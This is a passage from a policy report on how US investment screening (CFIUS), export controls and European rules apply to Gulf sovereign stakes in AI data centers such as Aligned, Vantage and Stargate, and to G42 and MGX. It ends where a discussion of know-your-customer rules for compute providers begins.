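For a fund with a general partner, only the state's stake in the general partner counts toward the threshold. The state now falls below it, so the result has changed although the state's position hardly has.

For MGX, the answer depends on how Mubadala, G42 and any other owners divide its votes. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* describes MGX as owned and controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun. If he holds it privately, his stake might not count as a government's, even though he is the national security adviser. CFIUS could still treat a company acting for the state as government-controlled when it assesses the risk.

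The rules also require filings for some investments in companies that make critical technology. Since an amendment in late 2020, this requirement has depended largely on whether exporting the technology to the investor would require a license. It matters for a chip designer such as Cerebras but hardly affects a company that leases out data center space.

### The tests applied to three structures

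The cases below assume a landlord with several American buildings, no grid-connected power equipment and no access to its tenants' data, so it is not a sensitive business. In each case, a Gulf state wholly owns the investor.

| | Limited partner | Largest shareholder | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it buys | 30 percent of an American-managed partnership, which buys a third of the landlord | 34 percent of the landlord, with two of six directors and vetoes over the budget and large leases | Land, on which it puts up its own data center |
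| Economic interest | 10 percent | 34 percent | 100 percent |
| Control of a US business | No | Almost certainly | No, because it has not acquired a business |
| Reviewable by CFIUS | No | Yes | Generally not, unless the site is near a sensitive location |
| Required to file | No | No | No |

An exception for investment funds would exempt the limited partner from review even if the landlord were a sensitive business. The limited partner can sit on the fund's advisory committee as long as an American general partner runs the fund, the committee cannot control investment decisions, and the limited partner cannot dismiss the general partner on its own or see technical secrets. The exception was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds*. Kuwait's interest in Aligned may qualify, depending on what rights came with its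 money.

The largest shareholder may no longer have control if it drops the vetoes and two other investors hold about a third each. Its two board seats would not bring the deal under CFIUS either, because the landlord is not a sensitive business. The fund's directors could then read reports on power use and site security without any review of the purchase.

Jurisdiction depends more on the battery outside the data center than on the chips in it. If the landlord buys a large grid battery before the deal, the board seats make the investment reviewable, and the filing becomes compulsory because 34 percent is above the 25 percent threshold.

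An investor that builds a new data center faces the least review but gains the most power over its computing, because it can choose the tenants, install its own chips and cut off access. US screening rules do not count new construction, or "greenfield" investment, as buying a US business. Buying an empty warehouse does not count either, but buying one with its staff, equipment and customer list does.

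A joint venture can also qualify for this treatment. In another example, a foreign company supplies money and managers, an American partner supplies land and equipment, and each owns half. If the land and equipment do not amount to a business, CFIUS has no control transaction to review. Many new data center campuses start in a similar way.

The main exception to the greenfield gap is for projects near sensitive government sites, where CFIUS has separate powers over real estate. Treasury lengthened the list of those sites in November 2024, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. Earlier that year, President Biden had ordered MineOne, a Chinese-linked company, to sell a cryptocurrency mine in Wyoming less than a mile from a nuclear missile base and remove its equipment. Like a data center, a cryptocurrency mine is a building full of specialized chips, so the order shows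 that a president can use investment law to close a computing site. But the order was based on the mine's location and foreign-made equipment, not on what the machines were calculating.

Proposed disclosure rules may soon give the Agriculture Department more information about who owns new data center sites on farmland. National Law Review reports that the rules would apply when the foreign interest is 10 percent or more, and would require American developers to name the foreign investors above them in the ownership chain. Officials would then compare these records with CFIUS's. The rules would not require approval of investments, but they might reveal the limited partners behind a campus before construction is finished.

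### Aligned, Vantage and Stargate

CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, and the public usually learns of one only when the companies announce it, as Cerebras did. The committee's silence about a deal therefore doesn't show whether it reviewed the deal. The terms of the three purchases give some idea of how CFIUS rules would apply to each.

Aligned is the most likely of the three to have gone through a review. MGX is reportedly its largest shareholder, which probably gave it rights that amount to control. Investors in a $40 billion purchase would also have a strong reason to file voluntarily, because an order to sell years later could cost them billions. A full review takes 45 days, and an investigation can add up to 45 more. Lapses in government funding also paused these deadlines for about four months across 2025 and 2026. All this would fit comfortably within the nine months between signing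 and closing, but antitrust clearance and arranging loans could also explain that gap.

If CFIUS did review the purchase and found that MGX was acquiring control directly, that was probably its last chance to review MGX's investment in the company. An investor cleared for direct control can generally buy more of the same company without another review. The example in the rules is an investor that goes from 40 percent to full ownership three years later. Any condition about tenants or security would therefore have to be in the original agreement.

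CFIUS may or may not be able to review MGX's stake in Vantage, which reportedly comes with a board seat. If MGX can veto leases or budgets, it might have control, which would make the stake reviewable. Otherwise, CFIUS could review it only if Vantage were a sensitive business, perhaps because of power equipment at one of its campuses.

Stargate looks more like the joint venture described in the rules. The partners announced a new company and MGX promised money, so CFIUS would have had little to review unless an American partner contributed an existing business. Much of the construction then went ahead under other companies, and each of their investors would need a separate analysis.

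### The argument over Paramount

The year's most public dispute over non-voting Gulf stakes concerned a media merger. The film and television company Paramount proposed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery in a $111 billion deal, with $24 billion coming from the sovereign funds of Saudi Arabia, Abu Dhabi and Qatar. According to *After Foreign Governments Dump Billions into Paramount-Warner Bros. Bid* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), Paramount executives claimed that CFIUS had no jurisdiction because the funds had agreed to give up their governance rights.

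Warren and three other Democratic lawmakers asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for a full review in June 2026. They estimated that foreign investors would hold between 49.5 and 100 percent of Paramount's equity. They pointed out that the 2018 law covers some non-controlling investments in companies with sensitive personal data, and that CFIUS can also review a deal structured to evade it. Federal Communications Commission Chairman Brendan Carr had said in May that CFIUS had a role in the matter.

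Paramount has a fairly good argument under the text of the rules. Holding data on millions of Americans makes a company sensitive, but for the rules to cover an investment, the investor must also gain information, a board position or a say in decisions. The size of its economic stake does not matter by itself. The lawmakers' strongest argument is the anti-evasion clause, but the examples of evasion involve a foreign owner who secretly buys shares through an American citizen. The Gulf funds gave up their rights openly, which looks more like compliance.

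Their practical argument is harder to dismiss, because a fund without votes can still influence a company that hopes for more investment, whether that is Paramount or an AI developer. The definition of control covers informal arrangements and "other means", but CFIUS would need evidence that the investors could actually decide company matters. G42 likewise accepted non-voting shares in Cerebras. A Gulf fund could also take non-voting shares in a data center landlord and keep most of the profit.

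Such a structure helps with oversight of computing power, because a fund with no directors, vetoes or technical information can't easily learn about a tenant's plans or interfere with a shutdown. But without a review, no government agency checks that the fund stays passive. CFIUS might be able to review a later grant of a board seat, but only if it found out about it.

### The America First Investment Policy

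Trump signed the America First Investment Policy on February 21, 2025, three months before the chip agreements with the Gulf. In it, he promised a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries, and quicker environmental reviews for investments above $1 billion. To use the fast track, investors must keep a verifiable distance from China and other adversaries. That could be the hardest part of qualifying for an Emirati fund whose sister company once relied on Huawei.

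Dechert notes that the policy also directs officials to consider wider powers over greenfield investment. Because the concern is access by foreign adversaries, those powers might cover a Chinese builder but not an Emirati one.

The policy also called for an end to "overly bureaucratic, complex and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from adversary countries. The Gulf states are not in that group, but the policy also stated a general preference for concrete steps that companies can complete within a fixed time over permanent obligations.

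This works well for some conditions. Officials can confirm that a fund has given up a board seat, sold a Chinese holding or removed a piece of equipment. Open-ended agreements are expensive for companies, and officials may collect reports that nobody reads.

The three kinds of oversight that concern computing power have no end date. A cloud company has to keep checking its customers because new ones keep arriving. Someone has to report each large training run as it happens, and an emergency cut-off needs testing for as long as the site operates. At Abilene, Oracle will probably replace the chips several times during the 15-year lease, and a two-year condition would expire long before the lease ends.

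One possible compromise is to make a single, lasting change to the company's governance. According to Kirkland & Ellis, the committee's report for 2025 is the first to name proxy agreements as a form of mitigation. Under such an agreement, a person acceptable to CFIUS casts the foreign investor's votes. Other measures include limits on who may hold certain jobs, approval of visits by foreign nationals, and a government veto over later changes of ownership. A proxy could, for example, keep MGX's directors from seeing tenants' plans, but would have no duty to look into what the tenants were doing. Officials would still have to check that the proxy was independent.

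CFIUS officials made 40 site visits in 2025, down from 79 in 2024, while the number of agreements they monitored fell only from 242 to 234. Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 15 new agreements and 23 terminated ones, and describes a "less strident enforcement posture", with no civil penalties disclosed.

Law firms explain the decline differently. Kirkland & Ellis mostly blames the lapses in funding and considers one year too short to establish a trend. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* also mentions the lapses but finds the drop in mitigation agreements consistent with the new investment policy. The share of notices that ended with conditions stayed at 12 percent, which favors Kirkland's explanation for now. The 2026 figures should help settle the question if funding doesn't lapse again.

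### The Known Investor Program

The fast track is called the Known Investor Program. It lets frequent investors give CFIUS information about themselves before they have a deal to file. Treasury announced the program in May 2025 and started a pilot that year. In February 2026 it asked for public comments by March 18 (PolicyRisk, *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). As of September 2026, the full program was due in 2027 (Fitzgerald, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, 2026).

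In *CFIUS Proposes Known Investor Program* (2026), Milbank expects the program to shorten reviews and help participants in competitive auctions, where sellers prefer a buyer that can close quickly. That advantage would matter a lot to a fund bidding for data centers.

Emirati investors file often enough to benefit. They submitted 18 notices (the long form) in 2025, after 21 in 2024 and 22 in 2023. China and Japan submitted more in 2025, but many of China's notices were repeat filings, and Mayer Brown (2026) puts the UAE among the top three countries by distinct transactions. A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* gives a total of 24 UAE filings, so the other six were declarations, the short form with a 30-day assessment. Japanese investors used the short form for 18 of their 41 filings. Emirati investors used it for a smaller share, evidently because they and their lawyers expect more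 questions.

France had the fifth-most notices in 2025, with ten, so Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait each had at most ten. The published counts cover every industry, so they do not show how many of the Emirati filings involved data centers.

Advance vetting could make reviews better as well as faster. The rules require CFIUS to consider the threat from the investor, the vulnerability of the American business, and the consequences if the investor exploited that vulnerability. Officials who already know who owns MGX and what links its owners have with China can spend more of their 45 days on the business. But advance vetting covers only the threat from the investor. If officials treated approval of the investor as approval of the asset, they could examine the purchase of a building that holds half a million AI chips no more closely than the purchase of a warehouse.

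### World Liberty and the conflict-of-interest charge

The Emirati government had lobbied for a faster process, and critics have asked whether a business deal with the Trump family also influenced the decision. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoun agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee cite press reports that Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front. At least $31 million reportedly went to the family of Steve Witkoff, a co-founder whom Trump had chosen as his Middle East envoy. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

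The Democrats list ten later policy actions that helped the UAE and argue that together they raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Two of the actions concern CFIUS: the clearance of G42's investment in Cerebras in March 2025 and the announcement of the Known Investor pilot in May. The pilot was announced less than a week after news that MGX would use World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance.

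In February 2026, Warren and Senator Andy Kim asked Bessent to have CFIUS look into the World Liberty stake. CFIUS could plausibly claim jurisdiction, because the reported 49 percent stake and two board seats could well amount to control.

Trump told reporters that month that he did not know about the investment and that his family was handling the business. The White House denied a conflict of interest, and World Liberty said neither Trump nor Witkoff had been involved in the transaction.

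The sequence of events does not prove an exchange of favors, and several of the actions have other explanations. G42's switch to non-voting shares made the Cerebras clearance easier. The fast track also covers investors from Japan and Europe. The Democrats' report comes from the opposition party and relies heavily on newspaper accounts.

There is a conflict of interest even without such proof. The president can fire Bessent, who chairs CFIUS, the committee that would review an Emirati purchase. The president also makes the final decision in contested cases, and his family has taken a large sum from a company linked to the chairman of MGX. Outsiders would find it hard to trust even a sound decision to clear Aligned without conditions, especially since CFIUS could not publish its reasons.

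### European and British screening

European governments rely more on lists and size thresholds, and several of those lists include ordinary data centers. The table compares the main European tests with the American one.

| Country | Data centers covered | Stake that triggers a compulsory filing |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Those that lease space to others, from 3.5 megawatts of contracted load | 10 percent of votes, for investors from outside the EU |
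| Netherlands | Those above 50 megawatts | 30 percent of votes, or control by other means |
| France | Those hosting certain sensitive data, with no size threshold | Control, or 25 percent of votes for investors from outside the EU |
| Britain | Mainly those serving certain public bodies; the government proposed in 2025 to add all third-party sites | More than 25 percent of shares or votes |
| United States | Those at submarine cable landings | 25 percent of votes, if a state holds 49 percent of the investor |

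A campus the size of Vantage's in Shackelford, planned at 1.4 gigawatts, would be 400 times the German threshold. Germany set that threshold out of concern for hospitals, banks and public services, which can fail if a data center goes down. An AI training campus could be far larger than the data centers these services rely on, yet an outage there could affect them much less.

The British proposal would remove much of the uncertainty. "Third-party" sites are those run for outside customers, so the change would cover landlords such as Aligned if they operated in Britain, but not a data center that a cloud company builds for its own use. Morgan Lewis says British officials are likely to look closely at foreign state investors whatever the size of their stake, and the government can call in deals below the compulsory threshold.

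This matters most for MGX in France, where it plans a campus with Bpifrance and Mistral. French screening generally covers purchases of existing French companies or businesses, so a newly formed venture may fall outside it for much the same reason as in the United States. But as a co-owner through Bpifrance, the French state can negotiate terms on tenants, chips and security directly.

The European Union leaves final screening decisions to its member states. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a revised regulation that requires every member state to screen foreign investment in at least a set list of sectors, including AI and some critical digital infrastructure. It also covers purchases made through a subsidiary inside the EU, such as a Luxembourg company, which a Gulf fund could sometimes use to avoid review under the earlier rules. National authorities would still decide what to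 ask about a data center.

### What screeners ask

Freshfields says screening authorities want to know the location of the data and who can get at it, whether essential services could withstand a failure, and how much the country would come to rely on infrastructure with foreign owners. It says these concerns can bring a data center within the scope of a review even where the law does not list data centers.

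MLex (2026) reported in June that AI agents, and the data centers used to train and run them, were among the main worries of CFIUS's security experts. It cited Mark Skerry, a lawyer who advises clients on CFIUS. Kirkland & Ellis also expected AI infrastructure to get disproportionate attention in 2026. Officials may therefore be asking privately about training runs, and a confidential agreement could include a duty to report them.

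The published rules don't require such a question. The mitigation measures that Kirkland & Ellis describes mostly control what the foreign investor can see and decide. None of them involves checking AI customers, reporting large runs or keeping an emergency cut-off.

CFIUS has a legal reason to stop there, because it may act only on risks that arise from the transaction. A dangerous training run by an American developer would be just as dangerous if the data center's landlord had no foreign shareholders. CFIUS could bar an Emirati director from seeing a tenant's expansion plans, or forbid the investor from obstructing a government shutdown order. It would find it much harder to use a change in the landlord's ownership as grounds for making the tenant report its training runs.

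## 2026: war in the Gulf and license-free chips for the Emirates

When Iran retaliated for American and Israeli strikes in 2026, data centers in Bahrain and the UAE were among its first targets. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* reported that Iranian drones hit two sites run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down in the summer, when a ceasefire collapsed and missiles struck Amazon's Bahrain data centers again. Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening the Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi.

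*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, Just Security, 2026) reports that satellite images showed work on the Abu Dhabi campus continuing, though the war had almost certainly slowed it. Shipping delays had raised the cost of materials, and foreign engineers, on whom the UAE depends heavily, had become harder to attract.

Before the war, the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States. The three researchers assumed a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5 percent of the investment each year. On those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

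The delay alone turns a two-month lead into a four-month lag. The extra construction cost and the insurance are fairly small relative to the total investment. A site costs roughly $11 million per megawatt for the building, or $38 million with chips, so a 100-megawatt site is a $3.8 billion investment. It would cost an extra $110 million to build and about $19 million a year to insure.

The consultancy DGA Group was more optimistic in *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers* (2026), published in March, before the second round of strikes on Bahrain. It expected American-led investment in the region to hold up over the long term because governments and companies had improved their contingency plans.

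### Gulf money kept going abroad

Abu Dhabi's funds seem to have kept investing despite the war, which could have led Gulf funds to keep their cash for repairs and defense at home. MGX closed its $49 billion fund during the war, and the purchase of Aligned Data Centers went through in July. The UAE's foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, told Bloomberg that month that the country was ahead of schedule on its $1.4 trillion American investment pledge. Leber and his co-authors add that MGX increased its commitment to the French campus and that Kuwait's sovereign fund was investing heavily in data infrastructure overseas.

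This is decent but limited evidence that Abu Dhabi kept its commitments. MGX and its partners had signed the Aligned deal months before the war, so completing it meant honoring a contract. Part of MGX's fund comes from outside investors, whose money Abu Dhabi could not have spent on air defense. A fund could also review its plans privately and make fewer new offers. There is much less evidence about Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which has large projects to pay for at home.

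The war may have made Western data centers more attractive to these funds, because a data center in Texas is out of range of Iranian drones. According to an article in Just Security, foreign AI investments may continue to look better than building at home.

### The July 2026 rule

The war also gave the UAE a new argument in Washington. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sheikh Tahnoun approached the White House directly after the fighting began. On July 10, 2026, BIS changed the UAE's status under the export regulations.

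The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, takes the UAE out of two country groups associated with missile and chemical or biological weapons risks and moves it into Group A:5, alongside close American allies. Countries in that group can receive many sensitive goods under a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which replaces individual licenses with conditions such as record-keeping. In the UAE, however, only recipients that BIS has approved by name or category may use the exception. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that BIS vets individual recipients instead of trusting the whole country because the UAE belongs to none of the four international export control regimes.

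Advanced AI chips still need a license unless the recipient is on a new list. These are its terms:

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
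| MGX | No, but BIS "intends to favorably review" license applications | No | Not applicable |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | No | No | Not applicable |

The promise to MGX covers semiconductors and servers exported to the UAE. It does not affect MGX's stakes in American data centers, where no export takes place.

Since May 2025, BIS had enforced the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement for chips only for certain country groups, and the UAE was now leaving the group that had kept it covered. To keep the requirement in place there, BIS wrote the UAE into the regulation by name for a less powerful class of chips and announced that it would go on enforcing the Diffusion Rule's requirement in the Emirates for the most powerful ones. An unlisted Emirati company thus needed a license for Nvidia's best chips under a rule that the administration claimed to have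 rescinded.

#### How a company gets on the list

A company asks BIS for an advisory opinion. Within 30 days, the commerce secretary must decide whether to approve it, and for which goods, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the company. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review export license applications, have no named role.

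G42 and Core42 can use the same route if their approvals run out. They would have to apply by about March 2 to be sure of an answer before April 6.

According to the rule's introduction, the two companies must reapply if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the April date. The regulation itself does not include this condition. It ends both approvals automatically on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS could therefore extend the approvals even if G42 does not change, and it would still have to act to keep them in force if G42 came under American ownership.

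#### The security conditions

The rule keeps a few safeguards. The company receiving the chips and every end user must be on the list. Approval does not override separate license requirements for dangerous uses and barred users. BIS weighs the compliance records of new commercial applicants for the Strategic Trade Authorization. It also keeps an export control officer in the UAE.

The published text does not limit the number of chips. It also does not require G42 to check who rents its computing power, report large training runs, meet any security standard for its buildings and networks, or admit inspectors. It does not mention remote access, so it is unclear how the end-user requirement applies to a customer in another country who rents the chips. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) concluded that the rules did not stop foreign customers from renting Emirati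 computing power remotely.

BIS had already written such conditions in January for sales of less powerful chips to China. That rule (BIS 2026) requires license applicants to list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or several other countries, or whose parent companies are there. The text in the Federal Register also requires the buyer to run "rigorous Know Your Customer" procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. On paper, a buyer in China therefore faced more detailed requirements than G42 did for better chips.

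Unpublished duties may fill some of the gap. The May 2025 framework included a promise to cooperate on customer checks, and G42 had agreed to a monitoring system for its Emirati clusters. But Washington attached its earlier security conditions to export licenses, which G42 no longer needs for chips. If G42 broke a promise now, the obvious penalty would be removal from the list. Squire Patton Boggs notes that the arrangement is purely administrative, so the government can revise it quickly.

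The list also affects investment screening in the United States. Egan, Leiter and colleagues point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that listed companies will have to make fewer mandatory filings with CFIUS, because one filing rule is tied to export licensing. This could help G42 if it again tried to buy into a chip designer such as Cerebras. MGX, which Steptoe confirms is not on the list, gets no benefit unless it is added.

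### The nationality of the parent company

On May 31, six weeks before the Emirati rule, BIS issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The guidance confirmed that sellers need a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This applies wherever the company itself is located, so a seller needs a license to supply a Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

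The requirement dated from November 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had moved it to another part of the regulations. When officials stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters were unsure whether the requirement still applied. Some Chinese companies evidently took advantage of the uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* cites a *South China Morning Post* report that Chinese AI companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. One source estimated the number of servers in the hundreds of thousands. BIS let legitimate data centers keep using chips they already had. In June, its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the requirement also covers servers containing the chips.

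The Emirati list is based on similar reasoning, but here it favors the buyer. In Abu Dhabi, Microsoft's subsidiary can receive chips without a license indefinitely because its parent is American. G42 can do so only until April, unless it becomes an American company or BIS approves it again. A company in the Emirates that is neither American nor on the list must apply for a license, even if it shares a building with the other two.

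Location still matters for Emirati companies, because the special requirement covers chips going to, or moving within, the UAE. At the time of the July rule, an Emirati-owned company installing chips in France needed no license under BIS's enforcement policy, since neither France nor the company's parent was on the enforced lists. A partly Emirati campus in France therefore faced lighter American export controls than an Emirati campus in the UAE.

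Minority stakes, such as a Chinese investor's 20 percent of a landlord, would normally fall outside a test based on the ultimate parent.

### G42 looks for American owners

G42 already has major American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that G42 was considering selling more shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In early September, Al Bayan relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars.

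Bloomberg also reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that G42's executives had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's summary of that report, the options were an American majority shareholder or a new entity set up in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on confidential discussions.

The deadline is a problem for G42 because its 5-gigawatt campus will take years to build, and lenders will want to know whether the company can still buy chips after April. A buyer for the majority stake may also be hard to find, because G42's main assets are in the UAE, within range of Iranian missiles, and its chairman is the country's national security adviser.

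#### What counts as a US company

The rule does not define the term. Leber and his co-authors cite a reported Emirati promise that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", which would be a stricter standard than moving its registration. The possible tests differ a great deal in what they would let Emirati shareholders keep:

| Possible test | What G42 would have to do | What Emirati holders could keep |
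|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Put a new holding company in, say, Delaware | All the shares and board seats |
| Headquarters | Also move its top management to the United States | All the shares and most board seats |
| Majority ownership | Sell at least 51 percent to American investors | 49 percent, perhaps with vetoes |
| Control | Also end Emirati vetoes and the right to choose executives | A passive stake and its profits |

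American majority ownership could mean little in practice, depending on how the shares are divided. If five American investors each bought 10.2 percent and Emirati holders kept 49 percent, the Emirati holders would be by far the largest group and would win any vote in which even one American investor sided with them.

The American investors' own money may also be partly Emirati. If an American private equity fund bought the 51 percent, and Abu Dhabi had supplied 30 percent of that fund's capital as a limited partner, Abu Dhabi's total economic interest in G42 would be:

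49% + (0.30 × 51%) = 64.3%

The fund's American managers would vote the 51 percent, so this might still be a real change of control. But one of the managers' largest clients would have most of the money at stake in the company.

The most useful existing definition of control is the CFIUS test, which depends on who can decide important matters. Under that test, G42 could have an American majority and still count as foreign-controlled when it bought an American company. If BIS used a looser definition, it could treat G42 as American for chip imports while CFIUS treated it as foreign for investments.

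A real American majority would make some difference to oversight, because Washington could order an American G42 to keep records, reject a customer or shut down a cluster in Abu Dhabi. But the site, the power supply and most of the staff would be in the UAE, which could give conflicting orders. An American owner that could rely on only a minority of board votes would find it hard to follow Washington's orders over the UAE's.

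### The arguments over the rule

The administration's reasons are mostly about the military partnership. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a major defense partner, its support in the American campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury), and its commitment to preventing the misuse of sensitive technology. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise of matching investments in American data centers. Officials can point to the UAE's export control system, which BIS praises in the rule, and to the two countries' longstanding cooperation against smuggling.

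The rule's figure for Emirati direct investment in the United States looks wrong. BIS puts it at more than $1 trillion, but the White House had put it at $35 billion in 2023. The larger number must include pledges, or holdings such as listed shares that do not count as direct investment.

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the decision a gift for which the United States got little in return. They argue that it makes it easier for Chinese companies to rent American chips in the Gulf, gives the UAE more influence over American AI policy, and encourages companies to put important infrastructure in a war zone. They also worry about theft of model weights, because the US government can now see less of what happens at the sites where models will run and has less legal authority over them. Apart from the promise about G42's ownership, they found no new security commitment from the UAE and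 no visible concession on China or Russia.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led White House work on chip controls under Biden, objected that the rule would worsen a chip shortage and slow American AI development, according to Il Foglio. BIS says the exports to the Emirates will not compromise data center construction in the United States, but it included no mechanism to ensure this. The January rule on China had one, requiring that production for Chinese buyers not displace production for American buyers.

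Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision corrupt, citing the Emirati stake in World Liberty, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. In February, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had told Congress that people making this charge wrongly assumed the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties to China.

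The critics somewhat overstate how free G42 now is. It is excluded from the wider exception for military and other sensitive goods, its approval for chips lasts nine months, and the restrictions on dangerous uses remain. Their criticism of what Washington gave up is stronger. Under licensing, officials could check each large shipment and set terms for it, whereas now they can only keep G42 on the list or remove it. Removing it would be a drastic step because the company is building a flagship American project.

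The military case for the rule may be sound, since an ally that helped in a war has a claim to drones and spare parts. But that help is weak evidence that the ally's cloud company will screen a customer in Singapore with hidden Chinese owners.

### Pax Silica and Saudi Arabia

Pax Silica, a US-led coalition launched in December 2025, aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chip factories to data centers. Countries join by signing a political declaration, as Qatar and the UAE did in January 2026. According to TNW, Helberg, who leads the effort at the State Department, told Congress that the monitoring system G42 was building might spread across the coalition.

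If that happened, the members would have a shared way to check on chips in several countries, which export licensing has never provided. So far it is only a suggestion. Members such as Japan and Britain might resist giving the US government information about their own companies' clusters. Helberg also described the system as a way to check compliance with American export rules, a purpose that would not normally cover a partly Emirati site in Texas.

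Saudi Arabia got nothing from the July rule. Its companies, like those of Qatar and Kuwait, still need licenses for advanced chips, and neither the Public Investment Fund nor Humain has a published promise of favorable review. Leber and his co-authors expect Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for similar treatment and doubt that the preference for the UAE can last.

Humain received at least some of its approved Nvidia chips in December 2025. By then, Saudi officials had begun to emphasize using AI over training new models. When Humain's executives appeared on a popular Saudi podcast in May 2026, they described big plans but gave few specifics.

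Saudi Arabia may prefer to be a landlord for other countries' AI companies. Marks's *The Landlord Question* describes Saudi interest in a "sovereign compute exchange" that would let the country influence the long-term price of computing, much as OPEC does with oil. Saudi Arabia would find it much harder to hold back computing than oil, because AI chips lose their value within a few years, while oil left in the ground keeps its value.

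Both countries hope to benefit from American hostility to data centers. A Gallup poll cited in AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area. In an Annenberg poll, local opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. The Gulf also offers cheap energy, as CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* notes. In November, though, American policy moved against building abroad.

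### Two changes in November 2026

A rule on remote access to advanced chips has been in force since November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country. The test of the parent's nationality, which already applied to companies that buy the chips, now also applies to companies that rent them.

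This answers much of the critics' complaint about the UAE. The July rule left restrictions on particular uses in place for listed companies, so the new control probably applies to G42 too. It would also cover the planned French campus if that site rented enough computing power to a Chinese company, whoever owned the building. BIS (2026) says the purpose is to stop evasion through data centers in third countries, so the control does not appear to cover sites in the United States.

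The rule also restored the formal license requirement for the country groups that include Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, which changes little for them because BIS had never stopped enforcing it there. It extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared diversion to China. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. In an unusual admission, BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. BIS normally writes export controls itself, and it had opened the Emirati market four months earlier.

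The second change may never become policy. On November 20, President Trump told reporters that American companies building data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". He warned that China would otherwise take all of them (Associated Press, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). He singled out a proposed site in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no rate, date or legal basis, and Rainey (2026) reported in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies* that he had not yet discussed the idea with his staff.

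The tax threat is hard to reconcile with the July rule, which lets eight American companies bring chips to the UAE without licenses so they can build there. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes the threat as a new policy risk for $153 billion of planned data centers in the region. If the tax were imposed, cloud companies would have more reason to build in the United States, and Gulf funds that own American landlords would gain tenants there while losing them at home. G42 needs American ownership to keep its chip supply, but that ownership could expose it to a tax on American companies that build in Abu Dhabi.

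## Know-your-customer rules for computing power, from 2023 to now, when a foreign state is part-owner

No general federal rule requires a company that rents out AI chips in Texas to find out who its customers are. The remote-access rule of November 2026 comes closest, because a seller must know whether a customer has a Chinese parent company in order to follow it. But the rule appears to cover only data centers outside the United States. Researchers proposed a broader duty in 2023, and the Commerce Department drafted one in January 2024. Both proposals rely on the seller to check its customers. Gulf ownership therefore matters most when the investor also owns the seller or is connected to the customer.

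### How the checks would work

American banks must identify their customers and the people who own them, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed something similar for companies that sell computing power. It would work roughly like this:

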